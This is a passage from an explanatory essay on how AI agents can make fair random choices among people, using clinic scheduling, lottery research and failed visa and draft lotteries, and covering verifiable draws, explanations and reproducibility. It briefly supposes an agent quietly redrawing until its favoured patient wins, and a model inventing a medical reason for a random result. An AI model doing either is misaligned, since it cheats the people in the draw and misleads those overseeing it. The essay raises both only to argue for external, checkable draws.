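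### When the odds match the claims

Suppose the clinic's staff judge that Ana, Ben and Chen have equal claims to the early slot and that the other seven patients can safely wait. The 0.3-quantilizer gives each of the three a one-in-three chance, which is what fairness requires. But their chances are equal only because the receptionist used all ten schedules equally often. If she had picked Chen's schedule nine times as often as Ana's, Chen's chance would be nine times Ana's, even though their claims are equal.

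A quantilizer divides the probabilities in D by the same number q, so it keeps their ratios, except for the action on the boundary. Its odds are therefore right for a weighted lottery if the receptionist already booked patients in proportion to their claims. She may have come close, since she would try to fit in urgent cases. But she may also have favoured people who rang early or argued with her, and the quantilizer would then give those people better odds.

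Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Position*, consider whether inconsistency in human decisions could replace a deliberate lottery. Judges often disagree about the same case, so a person whom one judge treats harshly might do better with another. The paper concludes that such inconsistency isn't good enough, because social biases concentrate the bad results on people from marginalized groups. This is a problem for any base distribution copied from human behaviour.

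Softmax odds match claims under a different condition. A softmax policy makes one patient exp(difference in score/T) times as likely to win as another. In a proportional lottery, the ratio of two patients' chances equals the ratio of their claims. The two methods agree for every pair of patients only if

score = T × log(strength of claim) + a constant.

Nobody built the clinic's scores this way. If the scores directly measure the strength of the claims, softmax at T = 1 gives Ana a 67 per cent chance against Ben and Chen, while a proportional lottery would give her 37 per cent. At T = 9, softmax matches the proportional chances for these three patients, but not for the whole list. When all ten patients are in the draw at that temperature, the top patient is only 2.7 times as likely to win as the bottom one, although the top patient's claim is ten times as strong.

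The score may also depend on things that give nobody a claim. For example, if the clinic adds two points to any schedule that lets staff go home on time, the odds for patients with short appointments rise more than sevenfold at T = 1.

An agent that draws between schedules can also give Ana extra chances because several of the schedules favour her, or give some patients no chance because it generated no schedule that favours them. The clinic can avoid both problems by listing the patients itself, drawing one, and then having the agent find the best schedule for that patient.

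Many random choices raise no question of fairness between people. An agent may randomly pick a room for Ana or the wording of a reminder sent to every patient, and a robot may randomly pick one of several equally safe ways to lift a box. These choices may need a safety justification, but nobody can complain of having lost a draw. A delivery robot's random choice between two streets does raise a question of fairness if each route puts different pedestrians at some risk, because the draw then decides who bears that risk.

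### Designing a lottery around claims

Jain and colleagues argue that organizations should often add randomness deliberately when they use machine learning to allocate scarce goods, such as job interviews or medical treatments. They take from Broome's theory the idea that everyone with a claim should get a chance, and set two conditions for a fair allocation:

- people with stronger claims have a better chance;
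- stronger claims do not completely override weaker ones, so everyone with a claim has some chance.

Always choosing the top-ranked people breaks both conditions, because everyone below the cut-off has the same chance of zero. An unweighted lottery breaks the first condition when claims differ in strength. The paper's main example of a lottery that meets both conditions draws one winner at a time. In each round, a person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of the claims of everyone still in the draw.

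The paper's two conditions, as formally defined, are easy to meet. If the clinic's scores put the patients' claims in the right order, a softmax policy over all ten schedules satisfies both at any positive temperature. At T = 0.25, the bottom seven patients together have less than one chance in 100,000, and they would probably not feel that the clinic had respected their claims. Broome's requirement of proportional chances would rule this policy out.

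Including everyone in a lottery is a problem when their claims are very unequal. Jain and colleagues take Hooker's objection to this seriously when a kidney would give one patient a 99 per cent chance of survival and another 1 per cent, but not when the chances are 51 and 49 per cent.

Their solution is a partial lottery. Suppose a training programme has 100 places and 400 applicants. It gives 50 places to the 50 applicants with the strongest claims, then holds a weighted lottery for the other 50 places among the next 100 applicants. Applicants ranked 51st to 150th have a 50% chance on average, and those ranked lower have none. This concentrates randomness near the cut-off, where claims are most alike and a small scoring error could change the result.

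The partial lottery still has sharp cutoffs. The applicant ranked 150th has a substantial chance and the applicant ranked 151st has none, although their claims may be almost equally strong. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) applies randomized selection to peer review and grant funding, and *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) studies versions intended to give more stable results.

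### Being turned down everywhere

The argument from claims applies even to a single decision. Another argument for lotteries concerns cases where many organizations make the same decision about the same person.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. By "arbitrary" they mean that the decision serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. A lender decides arbitrarily in this sense if it uses a poor model that rejects people who would have repaid. The lender loses money, but it doesn't owe its applicants a duty to maximize its profits. An employer that ignores its announced criteria, or rejects someone because of her race, may well wrong her, but the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination rather than the arbitrariness. They make an exception for criminal justice, because the people involved have a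 right to accuracy.

They think this changes when many institutions make the same mistake. Suppose a few graduates of Williams College in a model's training data all defaulted on their loans, and the model learned to reject everyone from Williams. If only one lender uses the model, a rejected graduate can try another, but if they all use it, she can't get a loan anywhere. Excluding someone from so many opportunities requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. Even a rule that increases the lenders' profits may not be justified if it does this much harm.

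Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Creel and Hellman note that different models trained on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, share many faults. Clinical models have a similar weakness, since they have relied heavily on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

Creel is an author of both papers, but they suggest different answers about whether a single decision is grounds for complaint. On the view that Jain and colleagues take from Broome, a qualified applicant who never had a chance has a complaint the first time it happens. On Creel and Hellman's view, the applicant usually has no complaint until it happens across many employers. The difference depends on whether the employer owed the applicant anything. A clinic plausibly owes its patients treatment, so Ben could complain about one unfair decision. A private lender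 could more reasonably say that it doesn't owe anyone a loan, in which case only the wider pattern is objectionable.

Jain and colleagues measure this pattern with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking and take the top quarter, 75 per cent of applicants get no interview. If each employer instead holds its own unweighted lottery, the expected figure is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32 per cent. The employers hold the same number of interviews either way, but more people get at least one under the lotteries.

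An unweighted lottery would ignore qualifications, so the researchers tested weighted and partial lotteries in simulations. Each simulated decision-maker had slightly inaccurate estimates of people's claims and could select a quarter of the people. The researchers treated a claim as the probability that selecting the person would benefit the decision-maker, for example because an interview would lead to a hire. With most claims close to the average, a partial lottery like the one in the training example reduced expected utility by about 2 per cent. When there were three or more decision-makers, it reduced the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20 per cent. Randomizing more places reduced expected utility by a disproportionately larger amount.

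### Drawing lots for help with unemployment

The simulations assume that someone knows, at least approximately, how strong people's claims are. Jain and colleagues also tested their methods on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, where they had to predict the strength of each person's claim. The records covered a group of 78,294 people who had not received help such as training. The researchers treated the 44 per cent who remained unemployed for at least a year as the ones who needed help, and imagined a programme with places for a quarter of the whole group.

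The researchers trained 11 versions of each type of model, each on a random half of the available training data. Everyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place. A lottery filled the remaining places from the people whom only some versions ranked that high, weighting each person by the share of versions that did so. MIT News' *Study* explains the principle with the example of kidney transplants, which often depend on how long patients are likely to live. If two patients' projected lifespans are only five years apart, it is hard to know who would live longer, so the decision should involve more randomness.

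The last three columns of the table show the percentage of places that went to people who would in fact have been unemployed for at least a year.

| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | Top-ranked people chosen | Lottery where versions disagreed | Lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 7% | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Random forest | 32% | 15% | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
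| Decision tree | 74% | 39% | 62.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 |

With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the programme drew 32 per cent of its places by lot, and the share of places going to people who needed them fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The loss was small because the random forest was poor at telling the people in the draw apart. The single decision tree varied more between versions, so more people entered the draw and the loss was larger. A lottery among everyone would have given about 44 per cent of the places to people who needed them.

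These results are encouraging for a clinic, but the lottery only protects people when the versions disagree about them. All 11 versions may confidently reject the patient who missed visits because the letters went to an old address. The lottery would then leave that patient out every time, whereas collecting better data would help.

Jain and colleagues tried to help people who differ from most of the training data by identifying the most unusual fifth of the group. They allocated any places that would have gone to people in this fifth by an unweighted lottery among everyone in it. This gave unusual people a chance, but with the random forest it lost 0.4 points, a large loss given that it randomized only 1 per cent of the places.

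A follow-up paper, *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), compared randomizing near the cut-off with methods that try to spread a scarce resource more widely by finding other, equally good models. In its case study, randomizing did better on every measure of fairness and reduced utility by about 1 per cent.

A lottery is only appropriate when people's claims compete. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from the decisions for which they recommend lotteries because a court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and one defendant's acquittal doesn't prevent another's. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that decides whether a customer is entitled to a refund, provided the company can pay everyone who is entitled to one.

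### When equally accurate models disagree

Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but give different results for particular people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants for a job, ten of whom are qualified. One model selects all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. The employer has no reason to prefer either model, but its choice determines whether Juan or Alice loses a chance at the job.

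Creel and Hellman recommend keeping several good models and picking one at random for each decision, a method that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in 2017. Suppose five employers each pick at random between two models, and only the second model would shortlist an applicant named Juan. He has a one-in-two chance of making each shortlist and a one-in-32 chance of missing all five. If every employer used the first model, he would miss them all. This method also gives successful applicants a better explanation than a plain lottery would, since at least one model rated them highly enough.

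According to Jain and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Cooper and colleagues instead recommends changing the training process so that models disagree less, and making no prediction at all about some people. On this view, the variation between equally accurate models is itself unfair. If Juan would have passed had the developers trained the model on a slightly different sample, his rejection is hardly evidence about his abilities. Picking between models at random would still make his result depend on chance differences in training.

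Cooper and colleagues retrain a model on random subsets of its data to see how much its predictions vary, and Jain and colleagues do the same to set the odds in their lottery. The two groups disagree about what to do with people whose results change from one retraining to the next.

In medicine, refusing to predict is often the better option. If equally accurate models disagree about whether a scan shows cancer, the doctor should order another test, because one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's. When goods are scarce, refusing to predict doesn't settle who gets the last available place. A person could review the uncertain cases more carefully, but if some candidates still seem equally deserving, the organization needs a way to choose between them.

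Making models more consistent could increase systemic exclusion. Suppose developers combine the two models into one that reliably gives the same answer, and it narrowly rejects Juan. If every employer uses the combined model, Juan gets no interviews. More consistent predictions are an improvement if they are also more accurate, but consistency alone makes it more likely that every employer rejects the same people.

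Some may object that random selection treats equally qualified applicants differently. Creel and Hellman reply that any model that selects Alice and rejects Juan already treats them differently, and that this mainly shows how the employer could use a better model. This reply is less convincing if fairness matters in single decisions. Even then, giving Alice and Juan equal chances treats them more alike than always choosing Alice does.

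### Why copies of an agent need separate draws

Random choice only reduces systemic exclusion if different organizations can get different results. Suppose four employers use copies of the same agent, and each interviews one of the same three equally qualified applicants. If the copies draw independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is

2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 16/81, or about 20 per cent.

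If the copies start from the same seed and list the applicants in the same order, they all choose the same person. Each applicant's chance of getting no interview is then 2/3, or about 67 per cent. Each employer's draw looks fair on its own, and each applicant's expected number of interviews is the same as before, but one applicant gets all four interviews and the other two get none. If a person has a chance p of success with each of m organizations, their chance of failing everywhere is (1 − p)^m with independent draws and 1 − p with a single shared draw.

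The employers could do better still by coordinating so that each applicant got at least one interview. Independent draws have the advantage, though, that employers don't have to share information about their applicants.

A company that supplies software to many employers could make this mistake without noticing. If it chose once at random between Creel and Hellman's two models and sent the result to all its customers, Juan would have a one-in-two chance of being rejected by every employer. To avoid this, each employer's software has to make its own random choice.

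If the agents' scores exclude someone by mistake, the clinics also have to draw from different groups of patients. When every copy uses the same score to form its acceptable set, a patient just below the threshold is excluded at every clinic, even if the draws are independent. Clinics could use different data, set different thresholds, or widen the group near the cut-off.

Running an agent again doesn't guarantee a new random draw. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) let Google's Gemini models choose random numbers by writing and running code. The models generally didn't set a seed in their code, which is normally good practice, but separate runs still gave the same results, perhaps because the software environment fixed the seed in the background. The results improved when the researchers told the models to use the current time as a seed. Gemini 3.0 Pro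 followed this instruction well, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes ignored it. Runs that started at almost the same time could still favour the same numbers.

If 100 clinics ran their agents at exactly nine o'clock each morning and seeded their draws with the time, many of them could get the same winning position on the list. Each clinic needs its own random number generator with a different starting state, and should keep it running between draws instead of restarting it from the same point each time.

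### Can language models draw lots?

Even without a shared seed, copies of a language model may make the same choice because they have the same biases. Recent experiments show that if a clinic asks its agent to "choose Ana, Ben or Chen with equal probability", it is unsafe to assume that the answer will be random.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. In one test, the models had to produce one of two outcomes with a probability of 0.7. The researchers asked for 1,000 results, either in separate requests or all in one response. The table gives the errors for six of the models, which are the differences between how often that outcome occurred and how often it should have.

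| Model | Separate requests | One long response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | under 0.001 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.02 | 0.13 |

A model that always gave the more likely outcome would have an error of about 0.3. If a clinic asked a model with that error to give Ana a 70 per cent chance and Ben 30 per cent, Ana might win every draw. Most models did better when they produced many results in one response, probably because they could balance later results against earlier ones. This doesn't help a clinic that needs one winner a day, because each draw would be a separate request. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions.

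Newer models have the same difficulty. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with stated odds, using nine probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. The models included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None reliably matched the stated odds without help, and showing them their earlier choices didn't solve the problem.

The order in which options are listed can affect a model's choice more than the odds do. In another of Foster's experiments, the models played a game in which the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either of two actions. Each of the three commercial models chose the action listed first between 348 and 355 times out of 360. Across the whole experiment, each action was chosen about half the time, but only because Foster had listed each one first equally often. If a clinic used such a model to choose among patients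 listed alphabetically, the model might choose Ana nearly every time.

Gu and colleagues found a large bias when they asked three Gemini models to choose one of four computer servers, with equal probability, for a security inspection. Over 1,024 requests, Gemini 3 Flash picked its least favoured server about 3 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked theirs about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the models had been choosing which of four patients to treat, one patient would have had almost no chance in a lottery that was meant to be equal.

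More capable models aren't necessarily better at this. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 problems that called for random answers, collecting 100 answers to each and checking whether they were consistent with the correct distribution. GPT-5.4 passed on 15 per cent of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5 per cent, while the small Qwen3.5-2B passed on 18 per cent. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed on 33 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every problem that involved shuffling a short list, the task most similar to drawing lots among patients.

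The models' errors could also disadvantage particular groups. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT 5.1 split simulated coin tosses 54 to 46 when the researchers asked in Chinese, but strongly favoured one side in French and Spanish. Zhao and colleagues asked models to describe people for image generation in given demographic proportions. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20 per cent, and it made 33.5 per cent of the people Asian instead of 6.5 per cent. An agent that selected real people in this way would discriminate against some groups in a draw that was supposed to be fair.

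Models can usually state the correct odds even when their choices don't follow them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that a model can correctly state that a biased coin should land heads 70 per cent of the time but still produce heads with the wrong frequency. The cause may be partly the training that turns a basic text predictor into a more useful model. When Gu and colleagues had OLMo 3 7B choose a random digit from 0 to 9, the version trained to reason gave the number 3 a probability of 69 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the basic version. Changing the temperature did not correct the errors in the models they tested.

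Supplying the randomness from outside works much better, because language models can often apply a random number correctly even though they have difficulty producing one. When Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use it to choose evenly among ten digits. In Foster's experiment, access to a random number generator also brought the models much closer to the stated odds.

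An agent with a random number generator still has some control over the result. Foster let the models request up to four numbers for each decision and choose how to use them. With the same freedom, a clinic's agent that preferred Ana could redraw whenever the first number selected Chen, which is another reason to run the draw outside the model.

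## Who answers for the result of a random choice?

The French physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum thinks some machines should draw lots so that nobody has to treat them as moral judges. His main example is a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash but can affect whom it hits. He explains this in *Randomness*, a conversation with Frédéric Serval, a data analysis manager at LEGO, on the website of the French telecoms company Orange.

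Grinbaum considers two other ways to program the car. The public could vote on whom it should spare, or the developers could write a formula that scores each outcome. He thinks neither can give an ethically flawless answer. A formula has to put numbers on lives, which may be impossible, and people judge an act partly by consequences that nobody can foresee at the time. Drawing lots would not undo the harm, but it would mean "removing the machine from the field of ethical judgement".

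A car that draws lots doesn't rank a cyclist's life below a passenger's, and nobody has to live with having picked the victim. But the people who built the car are still open to judgement. Suppose it can stay in its lane and kill one pedestrian, or swerve and kill five. With a fair coin the expected number of deaths is three, while always staying in the lane kills one. Developers who choose between a fair coin and a draw that is five times as likely to spare the five are deciding whether the number of people killed should matter. Someone also has to decide whether hitting a wall, at the passenger's expense, is one of the options, and how certain it must be that a crash is unavoidable before the car draws lots.

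Grinbaum also claims that users only need to think the choice is random. He is replying to Serval's objection that a computer's random numbers are never truly random. One of his examples is a program that does something its programmer never specified, so the result looks random even to the programmer.

Pseudo-random numbers are good enough for a clinic if nobody with an interest in the result controls the seed. But a choice can look random when there was no draw. Suppose the clinic's software always takes the first name on an internal list. Patients who didn't know this would all believe they had a chance, although most had none, and anyone who knew how the list worked could try to get to the top of it. If the way the software chooses is left unspecified, it could favour the same patient every time without anybody noticing.

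Grinbaum's own illustration counts against him. In the Bible, Joshua uses lots to find out who stole forbidden goods, and they point to a man named Achan, who protests. Joshua answers that the tribes will also divide their land by lot, and Achan confesses. On Grinbaum's reading, Achan sees that the people's trust in the procedure is at stake. This is a good reason for the lots to be honest. If the people found out that the lots had only looked random, they would have good reason to distrust the division of the land.

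### Three things to answer for

Someone who loses a draw can complain about who was in it, what the odds were, or whether the draw was honest. A different person often has to answer each complaint. In the clinic example, Ana, Ben and Chen each have one chance in three of getting the early appointment, and Ana wins. The questions might then look like this.

| | What a patient could ask | Who should answer | What they need to have kept |
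|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable set | Why were these three schedules good enough, and not mine? | The staff who set the threshold and the designer of the score | All ten schedules, their scores and the threshold |
| Odds | Why was my chance one in three? | Whoever chose the quantilizer and set q | The rule, the base distribution and the resulting probabilities |
| Honesty of the draw | Did Ana really win? | Whoever ran the draw | The seed, the program and the order of the list |

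Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If a faulty score keeps a patient out of a draw, for example, running the draw honestly doesn't help that patient.

Somebody also has to defend the decision to hold a draw at all. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed Judge James Michael Shull from office, partly because he had tossed a coin when two parents disagreed over who would have their child at Christmas. Shull said he wanted to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves. The court also considered other serious misconduct, so it might not have removed him for the coin toss alone.

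Shull's toss was a problem even though the coin was fair, because the parents had asked him for a judgment. He hadn't weighed the reasons on each side, so he couldn't know that they were equal. If he had weighed them and found no difference, the toss would have been easier to defend, but he would still have needed the authority to decide by chance. The officials who run the US visa lottery have that authority because a statute tells them to select people at random.

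### Two lotteries that failed

The United States offers 50,000 visas a year by lottery to people from countries that have sent few immigrants. The 2012 lottery drew almost 15 million applications during a 30-day period that began in October 2010. The State Department had promised everyone in a region an equal chance, whatever day they applied. According to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a federal appeals court ruling from the D.C. Circuit, the department posted the results on 1 May 2011 and closed the page four days later, after complaints that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days. By then about 22,000 winners had seen their results.

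The complaints were correct. People who applied in the first two days made up 98 per cent of the winners, when they would have made up about 7 per cent if applications had arrived evenly. The new program was supposed to shuffle the applications, but it took them in the order they were stored on the hard drives. The other 2 per cent won only because the database had stored some later applications in gaps between the early ones.

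The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) mainly blames poor testing. The office in charge had replaced a commercial statistics program that had worked for years with one it asked a contractor to write. The contractor's tests checked whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was right, but a program that doesn't shuffle can pass both. The same company wrote, tested and ran the program, and the department's independent testing team took no part.

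The department cancelled the results and held a new draw in July, which most of the 22,000 lost. Some had sued to keep their places, but the courts ruled against them. The appeals court described the department's software practices as negligent at most, and held that restoring the first winners would be at least as unfair to the second group. The ruling seems right. People discovered the fault because of a pattern in who had won, but it would have been a reason to cancel any list the program produced. Still, the people who had been told they had won bore the consequences of the mistake, and no court gave them a remedy.

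The US draft lottery of 1 December 1969 failed because of poor physical mixing. To set the order in which the government would call up men to fight in Vietnam, officials put the 366 possible birthdays into capsules and drew them from a glass bowl on live television. Men whose birthdays came out first had to serve first. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how two officials loaded a box one month at a time, starting with January, and used a cardboard divider to push each new month into the earlier ones. This mixed the January capsules with others 11 times and the December capsules only once. The officials then poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them, and the people who drew them mostly took them from the top.

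In a fair draw, the average number for each month should be close to 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020) lists actual averages above that figure for every month from January to June and below it for every month from July to December, with December lowest at 121.5. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that the probability of such a split was about one in 500, and that December supplied 15 of the first 100 dates and January six.

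The officials could have learned from an earlier mistake. In the 1940 draft lottery, workers poured in numbered capsules about a hundred at a time, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

John Tukey, the statistician who led the effort to repair the lottery, warned that "randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result". Both fair and badly mixed draws can produce either even or lopsided lists, so the monthly averages were a reason to investigate, but the strongest evidence is the account of how the officials mixed the capsules. A White House memo described the problem within two weeks, but in 1970 the government still called men up in the order drawn.

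Tukey's main advice was to combine two sources of chance. A result that depends on whether two people's coin tosses match is fair as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. For the draft, Tukey's group proposed matching the dates at random with the numbers 501 to 866, and then matching those with the numbers 1 to 366 in a separate draw. A fault in either draw would then do much less damage.

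### Making a draw checkable

Cheating is much easier with a computer than with a bowl of capsules. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that any result a random process could have produced is consistent with its rules, however unlikely it was. An operator can draw numbered balls from a tumbler only a few times an hour, but can run thousands of draws on a computer in minutes and report the one they like. If Ana wins, Ben can't tell whether she won the first draw or the fortieth. Insiders have also cheated lotteries by tampering with the software. An employee of the association behind the US game Hot Lotto secretly installed a program on the computer that controlled the draw and used it to buy winning tickets.

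The remedy that Kroll and colleagues propose relies on a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A program turns a file into a short code that gives away nothing about the contents. It also produces a key. When the owner later publishes the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the code, and in practice nobody can find a different file that does. The clinic could use commitments like this:

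1. It closes the list of patients and publishes a commitment to the acceptable schedules, their order, their odds and the program that will run the draw.
2. It picks a secret number at random, say 417,302, and publishes a commitment to that too.
3. It waits for a public number that nobody at the clinic controls and that did not exist when it made the commitments. Suppose that evening's state lottery gives 958,115.
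4. It adds the two numbers, which gives 1,375,417, and keeps the last six digits. Read as a decimal, this is 0.375417. Ana has the range below one third, Ben the range from one third to two thirds, and Chen the rest, so Ben gets the slot.
5. It records the result and reveals the secret number, the keys and the files. Anyone with permission to see them can rerun the draw.

If the clinic used only its own number, it could choose one that made Ana win. It can't do this if it has to commit to its number before the public number exists. As with Tukey's coins, the sum of the two numbers is random if either number is random and neither depends on the other.

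The secret number also stops outsiders from working out the result from the public number alone. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) applies the same idea to airport security. Officials commit to a secret number in the morning, roll dice in front of the public, and use the sum of the secret number and the roll to decide which travellers to search. Travellers can't predict the decision, but they can check it when officials reveal the secret number at the end of the day.

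A clinic that holds a single draw from a closed list could do without the secret number. According to the technology blog Educated Guesswork, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, picks volunteers for its nominating committee using a seed from something like future lottery results or the last digits of stock prices. *Verifiable Random Selection* (Thomson, 2023), a proposal for an internet standard, describes a method that computes a random-looking value for each name and sorts the names by it, so the order in which the organizer listed them makes no difference.

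In other designs, the order of the list matters a lot. If the clinic fills many slots from one seed, it could rearrange the patients until its favourites matched the winning numbers, which is why the first step covers the order too. The clinic could also refuse to reveal the secret number after an unwelcome result and claim to have lost the file. Observers would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could punish the refusal and assume the worst about the missing file. Without such a rule, the clinic could in effect redraw whenever it disliked the result.

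Fake entries are harder to rule out. The clinic could invent a patient and give that patient's winning slot to a friend. Ben could ask for proof that his own name was on the list, but he can't easily tell whether the other names belong to real people. Publishing all the names would expose patients' medical affairs. A zero-knowledge proof lets the clinic keep the program and list private while proving that the ones it committed to produce the announced result. An auditor could still demand to see the originals and check that the patients exist.

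This procedure would not have caught the visa error on its own. A program that never shuffles gives the same list every time, so anyone who reran it would have confirmed the wrong result. Somebody also has to check that the program does what the rules require. In this case, it would have been enough to run the program with two different seeds and see whether the winners changed.

### What to tell the loser

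Kroll and colleagues write that if a visa applicant could check the lottery in this way, the decision would be "fully explainable". This is true in the sense that the applicant could follow every step from the seed to the list of winners. But if Ben asks why Ana got the slot and he didn't, no fact about either of them explains it.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations so that they can stand up for their interests. They must know how an institution's rules work to plan around them and to object when somebody breaks them. This suggests that the clinic should tell Ben that his schedule was good enough, that he had one chance in three and why, how he can check the draw, and when the next one is. It should also tell him that he lost by chance and not because of anything in his records. Otherwise he might waste time trying to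 correct a fault that doesn't exist.

Telling a patient "You lost the draw" would be misleading if they were never in it. Someone whose schedule scored 7 needs to know the threshold and what lowered their score, because a mistake in the records would show up there. A clinic that sent everyone the same letter would be hiding how it decided who entered the draw.

EU law already requires explanations of some automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a person significantly affected by a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The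 court suggested that it may help to explain how different personal data would have led to a different result.

At the clinic, this kind of explanation would depend on the policy. Under the 0.3-quantilizer, the clinic should tell Ben that a higher score would not have helped him, while under a softmax policy it should tell him how much a higher score would have improved his odds. It can give either explanation without pretending that Ana won for a medical reason.

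The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including hiring systems. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems. If a random number decided between the last three candidates for a job, it would be hard to deny that the draw was a main element of the decision.

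Letting the agent write its own explanations is particularly risky. If a patient asks a language model why Ana got the slot, it may well give a plausible medical reason, even though she was chosen at random. To avoid this, the clinic should base its letters on the record of the draw.

### Can anyone rerun the agent?

Someone investigating a complaint can rerun a draw that took place outside the model. If the model itself picked the patient, rerunning the model may give a different answer, even at a temperature of zero.

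The cause is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A company that runs a language model usually processes several users' requests in one batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains that batch size affects the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. The scores the model computes for one user therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then differ.

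To see how often this happens, the researchers gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses were the same. The change also made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

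Small differences in wording matter more when the model controls an agent. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent handling a refund dispute. A few different tokens can make it look up the order in one run and pass the case to a human in another.

Engineers have since reduced the overhead of repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode introduced in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34 per cent. However, *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one user in a batch needs a repeatable answer, everyone else's requests can slow down too. In its example, one such request cut the system's total output by 56 per cent. The paper's alternative generates text at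 normal speed, then checks only the requests that need repeatable answers and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size of the server's calculations. It produced between 15 and 324 per cent more text in the same time than the method that makes batch size irrelevant.

To save time, servers often store the results of calculations on text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that reusing these results can also change the answer to a request, even when the server handles no other requests at the same time, which rules out batching as the cause. Storing the model's numbers with fewer digits, a common way to save memory, makes the problem worse.

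If the model draws the winner by sampling a token, the odds can vary too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed the most. A close decision between patients would usually fall in that range. Ben's chance could then depend slightly on how many other people were using the same server, and the clinic might never be able to find out exactly what his chance had been.

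Even a perfectly repeatable model would not be enough to reconstruct everything an agent did because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a database or a web page can change even when the seed is fixed. They recommend logging the whole course of events, including the text the model received, its output, the action the software took as a result, and what each tool returned. If the clinic has a log of the schedules, the scores and the random number, an investigator can check the draw by hand, even if the company has since withdrawn the model. But Kroll and colleagues warn that somebody could rewrite the log after a complaint, so the clinic should publish a commitment to it soon after each decision.

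Rerunning the model is still useful for checking the scores. Suppose Ben's schedule has a logged score of 9, the threshold is 8, and an auditor has the model score the same schedule 100 more times. If those scores range from 6 to 9, chance had already helped decide, before the draw, whether Ben was in the acceptable set. Nobody at the clinic chose those odds, and they would not appear in the log of the draw.

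## Does randomness make an AI agent too unpredictable?

A good record lets an auditor explain a random draw afterwards. People who deal with an agent also need some idea of what it will do next, and they seem to lose that if it chooses at random.

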